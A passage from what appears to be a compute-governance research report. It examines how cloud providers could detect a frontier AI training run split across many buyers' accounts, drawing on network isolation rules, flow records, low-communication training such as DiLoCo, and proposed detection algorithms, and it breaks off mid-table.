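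Two accounts can still place machines in one VPC if its owner shares part of the network. AWS's *Share your VPC subnets with other accounts* limits this to accounts in the same "organization", a formal grouping under one management account. The management account must switch sharing on, and someone must create a specific share (AWS's *Shared subnet prerequisites*). AWS logs every such request in CloudTrail. Ten buyers who used this route would therefore reveal to Amazon that they were connected. The limits AWS lists for EFA concern VPCs and zones, so EFA probably works between accounts sharing a VPC, though AWS doesn't say so outright.

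Google Cloud similarly confines each fast network to one zone and blocks the usual ways of joining it to another network, according to *RDMA network profiles*. Google's ordinary method of sharing a network between projects, described in *Shared VPC*, requires them to belong to the same organisation, except while a project is migrating. The list of features for RDMA networks doesn't mention Shared VPC, so it is unclear whether even projects in the same organisation can share the fast network this way. Google also blocks packet mirroring on these networks, which customers would otherwise use to copy their traffic for inspection. An outside auditor working through a customer's account would therefore need Google's own records.

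On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the boundary is usually a scale set, a group of machines that a customer manages together. Microsoft isolates scale sets from one another and tells customers who need RDMA between machines to put them in the same scale set or availability set. A scale set configured for InfiniBand holds at most 100 machines by default and 300 on request. A single buyer in the example needs 363 machines, so it would have to negotiate a higher limit than the documented one.

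Crusoe divides its fast network into InfiniBand partitions, which NVIDIA's *Infini Band Partition* defines as logical groups of machines used for isolation and load distribution. A Crusoe customer creates a partition and specifies it when launching each server. Crusoe's instructions don't describe sharing a partition between customers.

On this evidence, two accounts at the three largest providers cannot normally exchange data at full speed without a relationship that the provider has on record. Large customers may have private contracts with different terms, and smaller providers may enforce their rules badly. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt examined the security of smaller AI clouds in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026). According to Hedgehog, a network vendor, they found one whose settings let a single tenant see 532 hostnames and endpoints. Seeing another machine's name doesn't prove that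 a tenant could exchange updates with it at full speed, but a provider should still check the traffic rather than assume that isolation worked.

AWS also exempts normal internet-style traffic from its EFA limits, so two unrelated accounts can send each other data over the ordinary network without joining an organisation, though much more slowly. AWS's *ENA Express for Amazon EC2 instances now supports traffic between Availability Zones* (2026) gives a maximum of 25 gigabits per second for a single flow (one stream of data between two machines), which is less than 1% of an H100 server's total on the fast network. The accounts don't need a sharing agreement on file, but their traffic still passes through Amazon's equipment.

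### Recovering jobs from flow records

Providers have a commercial reason to work out which machines are running the same job. A customer may run several jobs on its rented servers without telling the provider which servers each job uses, and this makes a slow job hard to diagnose. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers these groupings from network records. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, has used it on a large training platform since October 2024.

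The system reads flow records, which list when a transfer began, how long it lasted, how much data it carried, which two addresses it connected and which switches it crossed. It doesn't need the contents of the transfers. It starts with each chip in its own group and merges two groups whenever a chip in one sends data to a chip in the other. Because traffic inside a server doesn't appear in the records, the system then merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

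Jiang and colleagues tried this on one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 chips, almost the same number as one buyer holds in the example. The system found 19 training jobs, and the internal customers who ran them helped confirm the result by hand.

It next works out how each job divides its model. For every pair of communicating chips, it uses changes in the gaps between transfers to find where each training step begins and ends. Then it counts the different transfer sizes within a step. Pipeline traffic comes in pieces of one size, while the larger data-parallel exchanges usually break into pieces of several sizes.

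On five jobs of 1,024 chips each, the system classified 96% of pairs of chips correctly from one minute of records and 99.61% from ten minutes. Most of the later work went into correcting pairs that it had mistaken for pipeline traffic. To do this, it applied a rule: if chip A shares data-parallel traffic with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group. With this rule, the system classified every pair correctly from one minute of records.

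Each step ends with a burst of data-parallel traffic, so the records also show how long each step takes. Jiang and colleagues compared the reconstructed timeline of one 1,024-chip job with logs from the training software and found an error of at most 0.3%.

These results are impressive, but the conditions were favourable because the customers were internal and nobody tried to hide a job. The 19 jobs averaged about 150 chips each. The tests ran on a platform for training language models, so they did not measure the false-alarm rate on a general cloud with many kinds of customer.

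The grouping method ignores customers' names, which makes it well suited to detecting covert aggregation. If two buyers' chips exchanged updates over the recorded network, the method would put them in one job. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this across accounts, but it follows directly from the merging rule.

The system takes only RoCE flows as input, so it would miss updates that the buyers sent over the slower, ordinary network. A provider could add those flows, but the same rule, under which a single transfer merges two groups, would then merge unrelated customers, who send each other small amounts of data all the time. To avoid this, the provider would have to treat two accounts as one job only if they regularly sent each other large volumes of data. It would have to set those thresholds without any published measurements of normal traffic between AI customers.

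Matching step times could also link accounts when the records omit the exchange between them, just as matching lines in power data could. Two unrelated jobs with eight-second steps that differ in length by only 0.1% would drift apart by a whole step in a little over two hours. The provider's switches would have to keep accurate time, and this too remains untested.

These methods also reduce the privacy of honest customers. Jiang and colleagues explain that tenants withhold the number of machines in a job and its parallel layout for privacy, but the researchers' system recovers much of this information. Avesani and colleagues note that developers often leave such details out of public reports as well.

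### Eight servers and two accounts

A small example shows what the provider should look for. Account A rents servers A1 to A4, and account B rents B1 to B4. Each server holds a full copy of a model with 20 billion parameters, so the corrections take up 40 gigabytes at two bytes per value.

If the accounts train separate models, each account's four servers form a ring, and each server sends 2 × 40 × 3/4 = 60 gigabytes per step, by the all-reduce formula. If the accounts train one model together, all eight servers can form a single ring, and each sends 2 × 40 × 7/8 = 70 gigabytes.

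| Link | Two separate jobs | One shared job |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A2, A2 to A3, A3 to A4 | 60 GB each | 70 GB each |
| A4 back to A1 | 60 GB | None |
| B1 to B2, B2 to B3, B3 to B4 | 60 GB each | 70 GB each |
| B4 back to B1 | 60 GB | None |
| A4 to B1 | None | 70 GB |
| B4 to A1 | None | 70 GB |

Six of the links exist in both cases and carry only slightly more data when the job is shared. A provider that examined each server's total traffic would notice very little. The links from A4 to B1 and from B4 to A1 make the difference, because they cross the boundary between the accounts. Jiang and colleagues' method would find two groups of four servers in the first case and one group of eight in the second. (In a real cluster, each link would probably consist of eight parallel flows, one for each chip in the server.)

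How much detail the provider needs depends on where the servers are. If account A's servers share one leaf switch and account B's share another, separate jobs send nothing through the spine, while a shared job sends 70 gigabytes each way at every step. *MonkeyTree* describes the same pattern at larger scale. When a data-parallel group spans several racks, each rack's switch has one flow entering and one leaving, however many of the group's servers are in that rack. When the accounts are on separate leaf switches, counting traffic on the links to the spine would be enough to distinguish a shared job from separate ones. If both accounts share a leaf switch, the provider needs records that include addresses.

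Other arrangements of the all-reduce would move the crossing traffic to different links without eliminating it. Both accounts can finish the step with the same weights only if each receives the other's total corrections, which amount to 40 gigabytes. So at least that much must cross in each direction, unless the developer compresses the corrections or exchanges them less often.

The provider can also estimate the size of the model from the amount of traffic that crosses. In the shared ring, 70 gigabytes is 1.75 times the size of the corrections, so the corrections take up 40 gigabytes, or 20 billion parameters at two bytes each. If the developer used four bytes per value, the same traffic would correspond to 10 billion parameters. The provider can compare this estimate with what the two customers told it about their models.

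### What placement requests reveal

Before any traffic flows, customers tell the provider what kind of machines they want and how close together they should be. A large training job works best with one type of server on one fast network, preferably in neighbouring racks. Matching servers help because a synchronous job runs only as fast as its slowest part, and because AWS doesn't support EFA traffic between certain older server types and others.

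A request of this kind from a single buyer is almost no evidence of covert aggregation. AWS recommends that customers using EFA put their machines in a placement group, which keeps them close together in one zone, so honest customers routinely ask for this. It is much more unusual for two buyers with no declared connection to ask to be near each other or on the same isolated network.

Buyers can also end up in the same zone by chance. Google offers its RDMA networks in a limited number of zones, and few of them are likely to have thousands of free chips at any one time. Unrelated customers who all want H100s may have only one zone available to them. Before using placement as evidence, a provider should count how often its existing, unrelated customers share a zone.

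Several kinds of ordinary customer would look like the ten buyers. Companies often give their subsidiaries or departments separate accounts, and AWS and Google present network sharing as a way to keep bills and permissions separate within one organisation. A reseller might rent a large block of neighbouring servers and divide it among its clients. In both cases the accounts would have matching machines in adjacent racks and perhaps a common owner. But if each account trains its own model, they would not regularly exchange updates, so flow records should be enough to rule out most of these customers.

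A joint project is harder to distinguish from a covert run. Two companies, or a company and a university, might each pay for their own servers and openly train one model together. Their traffic would be identical to that of a covert run, because the only difference is that they disclosed the project. The provider would have to ask the customers, then check that they had reported the combined compute to whoever needed to know.

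### What it costs to reduce the traffic

Using the ordinary network avoids an explicit link between accounts but can slow the run considerably. Each server in the example must send about 10 gigabytes to other buyers' servers per step. This takes about 0.025 seconds at 3,200 gigabits per second and about 3.2 seconds over a single flow at 25 gigabits per second.

If a step takes eight seconds and the chips wait for the exchange to finish, the run becomes 40% longer. The developer would need 140 days instead of 100, or about 41,000 chips to finish in 100 days. With one-second steps, the run would take more than four times as long. These estimates are pessimistic, since a server can open several flows at once and training software can send some corrections while still calculating others. A developer with long steps might accept the delay. But the buyers would send just as much data per step,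 so the provider could still find them by measuring traffic between accounts.

Buyers who take turns need far less traffic, because they hand over the model only nine times. At 12 bytes per parameter, a common figure when the optimiser's stored values are included, each transfer is about 12 terabytes and could be mistaken for a backup or a large dataset. In the parallel version with eight-second steps, each buyer sends about 3.9 million terabytes over the run. Flow records are therefore a good way to find parallel buyers, but they work poorly for buyers who take turns, whose start and stop times are likely to reveal more.

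Parallel buyers could also try to send less. With eight-second steps, each sends an average of 450 gigabytes per second to the next buyer in the ring. If the provider reviewed every pair of unrelated accounts that exchanged more than 1 gigabyte per second, the buyers would have to cut their traffic 450-fold to avoid review. Using one byte per value instead of two would only halve it. Low-communication training can cut it much further, but the model may learn less well because its copies diverge between exchanges. Without compression, every buyer would still send a burst of 3.6 terabytes at each exchange, which a provider could miss if it looked only at average traffic.

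## Runs spread over distant sites with little communication

If low-communication training cuts the traffic between the ten buyers enough, they no longer need to share a building, a provider or a fast network. An observer then has to find their exchanges among ordinary internet traffic.

### From DiLoCo to Decoupled DiLoCo

Arthur Douillard and other researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in 2023. Every group of chips starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own data for H steps. The groups then compare how far their weights have moved. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, write the average movement as

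Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

where M is the number of groups, θ_start is the set of weights they all started from, and θ_m is the set that group m has reached. A second optimiser treats Δ as one large correction and applies it to θ_start, and every group continues from the result. This optimiser also carries over part of its earlier corrections, a technique called momentum, which produces much better models than simply averaging the groups' weights.

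If H is 30, the groups exchange data once every 30 steps instead of at every step, which cuts total traffic 30-fold. But each exchange is still a burst as large as the whole model. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, which also lowers peak traffic.

With both of these methods, the groups still wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in April 2026, removes the wait. A program called the syncer collects a fragment of the model from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends out an updated version. A group that breaks down misses some rounds and catches up later. In the experiments, the model was split into 24 fragments and each group sent and received one at every step, so the traffic was closer to a steady stream than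 a series of bursts.

This rules out one test a provider might try with power data, which is to slow one buyer's chips and see whether the other buyers' power draw falls. The other buyers' chips would carry on without waiting, so their power draw wouldn't fall. Suspending one account wouldn't stop the run either. The buyers wouldn't need matching machines, since Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two types of Google chip that ran at different speeds.

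The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones, at least at small scale. With eight groups, models of 5 and 9 billion parameters scored slightly higher than the conventional versions on text benchmarks and one to two points lower on image benchmarks. Google's researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, about as fast as in a single data centre. Conventional training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth.

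Compressing the updates reduces the traffic further, but too much compression damages the model. Storing each value of the update in 4 bits instead of 16 raised a 2-billion-parameter model's prediction error by only 0.09%. Using 2 bits raised it by 32%, which made the model useless for most purposes.

### The largest published run

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, reached 2 bits per value by a different method. Each participant sent only the largest changes, about one value in 64, and added the rest to its next update. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. The resulting 72.7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula.

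Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system paid participants for useful work. At least 70 took part in total, with an average of 17 contributing to each exchange. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, roughly equal to 18 H100s. Participants trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, which took about 70 seconds each, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-based run with a 10-billion-parameter model, chips were computing about 82% of the time.

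The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with Llama's 84.3%. Meta trained its model on almost twice as many tokens, but the two also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training across distant sites. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind the frontier models of 2026.

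In May 2026, Rahman called this the largest published run based on DiLoCo. Two months later, Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article enthusiastic about decentralised training, still listed it as the record holder for parameter count. The same article mentions a June run in which Pluralis trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on many more machines, using thousands of assorted chips, some from gaming computers.

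Large companies have probably trained bigger models across several sites, but over much faster links. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, and quotes an analyst who put Microsoft's contracts to connect its data centres with fibre at over $10 billion. Such runs are weak evidence of what a developer could do over ordinary internet connections.

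The compute used in the 72-billion-parameter run was about half the proposed treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP and one-twentieth of the European threshold. The example run is more than 200 times larger. The 72-billion-parameter run was also entirely public, so it is not evidence that a developer could keep such a run secret.

### What would leave each site in the example

Suppose each step of the example run takes ten seconds, so a 100-day run contains 864,000 steps. At two bytes each, the corrections for a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. A site that sent one full copy at every step would therefore send 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 terabits, per second. This estimate assumes one copy for simplicity; a ring exchange among ten buyers needs 1.8 times as much.

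| Reduction in traffic | Where the figure comes from | Average sent by each site | Total over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full synchronisation at every step | 1.6 terabits per second | 1.7 million terabytes |
| 96-fold | Decoupled DiLoCo's settings, with 4-bit updates | 17 gigabits per second | 18,000 terabytes |
| 1,000-fold | A reduction that Seferis and Fist consider | 1.6 gigabits per second | 1,700 terabytes |
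| 3,000-fold | Close to the Covenant-72B settings | 530 megabits per second | 580 terabytes |

The figure in the last row is rounded. Lidin and colleagues report compressing each update more than 146-fold, and exchanging updates once every 30 steps raises the total reduction to about 4,400-fold. Their settings imply that they started from four bytes per value. Starting from two bytes, as in the example, the reduction is about 2,200-fold. Nobody has shown that a trillion-parameter model, about 14 times the size of theirs, would tolerate this much compression.

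The amount of data each site sends depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of chips at the site. If the developer used a hundred smaller sites instead of ten, with the same step time and exchange schedule, each would still send 530 megabits per second, and the total traffic would be ten times as large. Splitting a run across more, smaller sites therefore makes each site's electricity use easier to overlook, but not its traffic.

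Incoming traffic could be much heavier. In the Covenant-72B run, every participant downloaded everyone else's updates and added them up itself. Ten buyers doing the same would each receive about 4.8 gigabits per second. They could avoid this by having one machine add up the updates and send back a single result, but that machine would then connect to all ten buyers.

### How this compares with ordinary traffic

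In the previous section's example, a provider reviewed any pair of unrelated accounts that exchanged more than 1 gigabyte per second. A site sending 530 megabits per second sends 67 megabytes per second, about one-fifteenth of that threshold. This is also about 2% of what AWS allows for a single flow between two machines. Each server would send about 1.5 megabits per second if the traffic were spread over one buyer's 363 servers.

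The same traffic would stand out at a home or small office. Rahman cites average American broadband speeds of 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads, so each site in the example would upload at more than nine times that average upload speed, continuously for 100 days.

These are limits on what a connection can carry. To recognize unusual traffic, a provider would also need to know what its AI customers normally send. By a rough calculation, each buyer's tenth of the training text is 1.7 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes at four bytes per token, so a company training on text would download far less than 580 terabytes. Backups would be a better disguise, because a company that stored a 12-terabyte copy of its model's training state elsewhere every two days would send about as much as one of the ten buyers. Customers who work with video might also move hundreds of terabytes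 for legitimate reasons.

The Covenant-72B run provides a check against a real case. With 146-fold compression, an update for that model takes up about 2 gigabytes. Sending one every 21 minutes requires an average of only 12.5 megabits per second, well within the capacity of an ordinary home connection, and downloading the other participants' updates requires about 200 megabits per second. Lidin and colleagues assume that uploads don't exceed 110 megabits per second, but at that speed an update would take about 145 seconds to send, twice the 70 seconds they report for the whole exchange. The participants may have had faster connections, but that wouldn't change the average traffic.

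### What spreading out would cost

Rahman modelled a more extreme case than the ten buyers, in which a developer buys its own chips and keeps every site below the registration threshold. That threshold comes from a treaty Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would require owners to register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. The sites connect over the internet at 100 megabits per second, and the developer has about two years to finish the run.

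Distance makes each operation less useful, so Rahman multiplies the number of operations performed by an efficiency factor η:

C_local = C_performed × η.

C_local is the amount of training that would have had the same effect in a single cluster. The factor η is the product of the efficiencies that remain after several losses. One loss occurs because the copies of the model drift apart when they rarely exchange updates. Rahman estimates the efficiency remaining after this loss as 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging updates every 50 steps wastes about 9% of the compute. Compression wastes another 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have each learned from different data, which can leave between 15% and 90% of the compute effective. A model too large for one site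 loses more efficiency because the sites must also send each other compressed intermediate results.

Rahman then applies a quality penalty, χ:

C_quality = C_local × χ.

This penalty exists because small sites have little memory. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is too little even for the weights of the example's trillion-parameter model. A developer with many small sites therefore has to train a smaller model on far more text than is efficient. C_quality is the compute that a developer with one large cluster and a well-chosen model size would need to train an equally good model.

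| Threshold passed | Modelled hardware cost | Operations actually performed | Equivalent compute in one well-planned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At 10^25 FLOP, the hardware costs about three times as much as it would at a single site. Passing a threshold ten times higher multiplies the cost by about 120. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model about as good as one trained centrally with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Rahman thinks the quality penalty is too harsh in milder cases, because developers often train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run.

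The third column matters legally because Rahman considers a threshold passed when C_local reaches it, while the European and Californian rules count all operations performed, however little they contribute to the model. Under those rules, a distributed run reaches the threshold sooner and at lower cost than the table suggests. A developer would have to spend more than $31 million to match a model from a centralized run of 10^25 FLOP.

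The length of the run affects the cost even more. The two-year limit assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. Rahman estimates that under current conditions, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worthwhile, because a later run with better hardware and software would overtake it. Performing the same operations in that time would take over five times as many chips, raising the cost from $31 million to more than $160 million, before allowing for the extra losses from using more sites.

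All of these cost estimates are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. With more cautious assumptions about compressing intermediate results, the quality-adjusted compute of a run with 2,000 sites falls by about half. Rahman also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text without repeating any. It seems fairly safe to conclude that scattered sites can pass the lower thresholds, but the $3.8 billion figure could be far off.

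Ten large rented clusters would probably lose much less compute than thousands of tiny sites. In Rahman's model, a run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP spread over nearly ten sites loses 40% of its compute. If the same loss applied to the example, the developer would need about 48,000 chips instead of 29,000. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the penalty shrinks as models grow, and Google's tests with eight groups showed hardly any loss of quality. Splitting the run among the example's ten buyers could therefore require anywhere from almost no extra chips to about two-thirds more.

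### Whether anyone would notice the exchanges

Seferis and Fist expect cloud providers to notice such a run. They argue that even if communication were cut a thousandfold, the buyers would still exchange a lot of data at regular intervals, and a training job normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world. Rahman thinks evaders have the advantage. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only its volume and destination, and in Rahman's model a scattered run can exceed 10^25 FLOP while using less than 40 megabits per second at each site.

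The argument from size depends on where the provider sets the limit. Seferis and Fist suggest flagging accounts whose exchanges exceed a limit a few orders of magnitude below full synchronisation. In the example, full synchronisation adds up to 1.7 million terabytes per buyer. A limit 1,000 times lower (1,700 terabytes) would miss a buyer who sent 580 terabytes. A limit 10,000 times lower (170 terabytes) would flag that buyer, but also any honest customer who backed up a very large model once a week.

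Regular timing is a less dependable sign than total traffic. A 3,000-fold reduction could come from compressing each update 150-fold and sending it every 20 steps. That would produce a burst of 13 gigabytes every 200 seconds, which would be easy to recognise. Decoupled DiLoCo replaces the bursts with a nearly continuous stream. Rahman adds that a site with spare capacity on its connection could make its traffic irregular without slowing the training. The site still has to send the same total, so a provider would do better to add up each account's traffic over several weeks than to look for regular bursts.

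Outside contact is also more common than Seferis and Fist suppose. Honest customers fetch training data from storage and save copies of their work elsewhere. Participants in the Covenant-72B run never needed to connect to one another directly, because they exchanged updates through cloud storage. A provider looking for traffic between two buyers would find none in such a case. The storage company could still see a group of accounts repeatedly downloading one another's files, which would be stronger evidence than the amount of data alone.

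Their remaining argument was that researchers had tried low-communication training only on models of up to a billion parameters, with four servers. This was a fair objection to the first experiments, but the largest model trained this way is now more than 70 times bigger. A much larger gap in total compute remains.

Neither Seferis and Fist nor Rahman tested a detector on recorded traffic, and Rahman calls for more research into whether any method would work. The figures of 40 and 530 megabits per second are for different runs. On the example's numbers, the exchanges stay large for a trillion-parameter model, as Seferis and Fist say, but can be small for a model that fits on small sites, as Rahman says.

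A detector might also be useful even if developers can evade it by sending less data, because doing so raises their hardware costs. In Rahman's model, the hardware for 10^25 FLOP costs $13 million when each site has a connection of 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. A developer who had to stay below 30 megabits per second to avoid attention would pay about four times as much as one who could use 100. But millions of innocent connections also carry more than 30 megabits per second.

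Reinforcement learning could make the exchanges even smaller. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. According to Transformer, this stage needs fewer updates between chips than earlier training, although a researcher it quotes warns that the effect is uncertain. California's threshold counts the compute used in this stage, so a developer might keep the first stage at one site and spread the rest across several.

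### Rented clusters and private sites

The two sides also imagine different observers. Seferis and Fist assume the developer rents from fewer than ten providers, all of which check their customers and share reports. Rahman assumes the developer owns every chip and an internet provider is the only company that can watch the traffic.

A cloud provider that rents 2,900 chips to one customer already has other records of what that customer is doing, and it has few customers of that size. If it had 200 of them and its traffic test wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent ones, it would have to make about 20 enquiries, which a small team could handle. So even a fairly poor test could be useful, provided the provider could check the customers' answers.

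The same test would not work for small, privately owned sites. A site just under the registration limit holds about one rack of H100s, which needs about 18 kilowatts by Meta's planning figure. Nobody outside would see the chips, and the electricity company would see a load that many small businesses could have. An internet provider that tested a million business connections with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 1,000 innocent customers. Purchase records, chip registries and reports from staff seem more promising than traffic data.

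Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about decentralised training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. According to the article, connecting many sites would also require huge amounts of fibre, and regulators could easily spot the construction work.

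The article appeared before the 72-billion-parameter run, and its point about fibre is now weaker, because a site needs only a good commercial connection to communicate at 530 megabits per second. The short list of companies is a stronger argument, because the example run still needs about 29,000 H100s and few firms can supply that many. But low-communication training lets a developer combine clusters that are too small to train a frontier model alone. Dozens of smaller cloud companies could each supply a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and a reporting scheme that covered only the largest providers would miss them.

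Colocation, in which a developer places its own servers in another company's building, falls between the two cases. The landlord supplies the electricity and often the internet connection, so it can measure the use of both, but it can't read the chips' counters and may not know what the servers do. A developer could also combine rented clusters with private ones. The cloud provider would then see a customer exchanging hundreds of terabytes with an address it knew nothing about, and only the customer could say what was at the other end.

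## Linking jobs across accounts by schedule and identity

Buyers who exchange very little data, or who take turns and transfer the model only at hand-offs, may leave too little traffic for a provider to link them. The provider still knows when each customer's jobs ran and who signed the contracts. Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms that combine such records with measurements of compute and traffic. Their paper, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, gives enough detail to try the algorithms on the ten buyers.

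### Sorting jobs into three groups

The first algorithm labels each job "training", "potentially training" or "non-training". The provider asks the customer what the job is for, and if the customer answers "training", the job gets that label. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with thresholds: the total operations the rented chips could perform, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A job that reaches all three thresholds is labelled "training", one that reaches one or two is labelled "potentially training", and one that reaches none is labelled "non-training".

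Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations for the first threshold and describe how to choose the rest. The other values in this table follow from their descriptions and the example run.

| Threshold | How to set it | Value for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute, first algorithm | A few orders of magnitude below the legal limit | 10^24 operations |
| Total compute, second algorithm | The legal limit | 10^26 operations |
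| Speed | So low that a frontier run would take three to four years | 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second |
| Bandwidth between servers | The speed of the best links between AI chips | Hundreds of gigabytes per second |
| Data exchanged between jobs | Model size times number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude | 1,700 terabytes after a 1,000-fold reduction |

The first compute threshold is a hundred times lower than the legal limit because several small jobs may add up to a large one. The speed threshold comes from the assumption that no developer will spend more than about 18 months on a run. If inspectors check everyone who could finish in less than three or four years, a developer who trains slowly enough to avoid inspection will have a model that is out of date before it is ready. A cluster of 800 to 1,060 H100s running at full speed reaches the speed threshold.

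### Adding up one customer's jobs

The second algorithm takes one customer's identity and list of jobs, and keeps the jobs that might be training. It then repeats three checks for every stretch of time:

1. It finds jobs that ran one after another and adds up their compute. It also divides the total by their combined duration to get an average speed.
2. It finds jobs that ran in parallel and exchanged more data than the threshold allows, and does the same sums.
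3. It combines the consecutive and parallel jobs and does the sums again.

If the compute or speed reaches its threshold in any check, the customer is "to be inspected". Otherwise the customer is "benign".

Anyone implementing this would have to fix two details. The written steps keep only jobs labelled "potentially training", so they would leave out every job a customer had honestly declared as training. The surrounding text suggests that Seferis and Fist meant to include both labels. The list also covers only running or submitted jobs, so the provider would have to keep finished jobs on it to add up a run whose earlier parts have ended.

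### Ten, forty and 260 buyers

Each of the ten parallel buyers accounts for about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the first algorithm's compute threshold. The algorithm counts what the chips could have done at full speed, which raises the figure to 2.5 × 10^25. The developer would need more than 250 buyers to bring each share, counted this way, below 10^24.

| | 10 buyers | 40 buyers | 260 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
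| H100s per buyer | 2,900 | 725 | About 112 |
| Possible operations in 100 days | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^23 |
| Possible operations per second | 2.9 × 10^18 | 7.3 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| First algorithm, if the buyer doesn't declare training | At least "potentially training" | At least "potentially training" | Depends on the bandwidth threshold |
| Second algorithm, one buyer at a time | To be inspected | Benign | Benign |

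With ten buyers, the second algorithm selects all of them because each has about three times the speed that the threshold allows. But it doesn't link them to each other. It would also select ten unrelated companies with clusters of this size, so an inspector would still have to discover that the ten jobs belonged together.

With forty buyers, each falls below both limits in the second algorithm. Together, though, they are about 37 times as fast as one buyer at the speed limit, because the speeds of parallel jobs add up. Seferis and Fist say that speed, unlike total compute, doesn't add up across jobs, but that is true only of jobs that run one after another. The algorithm would add the buyers' speeds only if the provider already treated them as one customer and they exchanged enough data.

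With 260 buyers, the bandwidth threshold becomes important. If "bandwidth" means the capacity of the links, a small cluster of ordinary H100 servers might reach it, and each job would still count as potentially training. If each job fell below this threshold too and its buyer didn't declare any training, the second algorithm would ignore the jobs and miss the run, even if the provider knew that one person owned all 260 companies.

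The algorithm works better on buyers who take turns. Finishing the example run within 18 months requires an average of 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, about twice the speed limit. The average speed of a chain of jobs can't be higher than that of its fastest job, so at least one buyer must exceed the limit. The provider would inspect that buyer even without knowing about the others, and could ask where its partly trained model came from. This supports Seferis and Fist's claim that splitting a run into consecutive jobs makes little difference, as long as the provider can carry out that many inspections.

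### The weak points in the argument

The main gap is that the second algorithm starts from one customer's identity. Seferis and Fist assume that providers run know-your-customer checks and therefore know who runs each job. But the ten buyers are separate companies with separate names, and the algorithm has no way to find out who is behind them. For treaty verification, Scher and Thiergart recommend assuming instead that one actor may be coordinating all of a cloud provider's customers.

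A provider could follow that advice for parallel jobs, because heavy traffic between two accounts is evidence of a link. It couldn't do so for consecutive jobs, because the algorithm adds these up without requiring any sign that one job continued another's model. Pooling all customers' jobs would soon produce a total of 10^26 from unrelated work.

Total compute can be misleading even for a single honest customer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that a developer's experiments and revisions can bring its total compute to two to four times that of the final training run. A company whose finished model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore use 8 × 10^25 in total. An estimate that assumes the chips ran at full speed would raise this to 2 × 10^26, twice the Californian threshold, although no single model came near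 it.

Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can pay for a frontier run, so unnecessary inspections should be rare and cheap. That is plausible for a threshold of 10^26 operations but less so for one that a company with 1,000 H100s can reach. With newer B200 chips, it would need only 350 to 470. They also cite estimates that each year, developers need only about a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. If regulators lowered the legal limit to keep pace, the speed threshold would fall with it, to roughly 100 H100s after two years.

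Seferis and Fist argue that disguise can only add activity, which is fairly convincing for total compute. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most successful disguise rearranged the training work without adding a separate activity, but it still increased the compute needed. The argument fails for bandwidth between accounts, which low-communication training can reduce a thousandfold or more. Seferis and Fist treat such training as a separate problem and concede that their method would fail if the buyers hardly had to communicate.

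They didn't run either algorithm on real or simulated jobs, so they report no detection or false-alarm rate. They demonstrate the algorithms only by reasoning through each type of structuring under their assumptions. The paper makes a good case that a provider could add up the right jobs once it knew which ones they were, but it leaves the problem of how to link separate buyers largely unsolved.

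### When jobs start, stop and change hands

Timing could help link jobs across accounts. Egan and Heim expect customers who spend tens of millions of dollars on a rental to negotiate with a sales team and request scarce chips in advance. The provider would therefore usually know the type and number of chips and the reservation dates before the job began.

| Signal | Buyers synchronising every step | Buyers exchanging updates rarely | Buyers taking turns | Innocent explanation |
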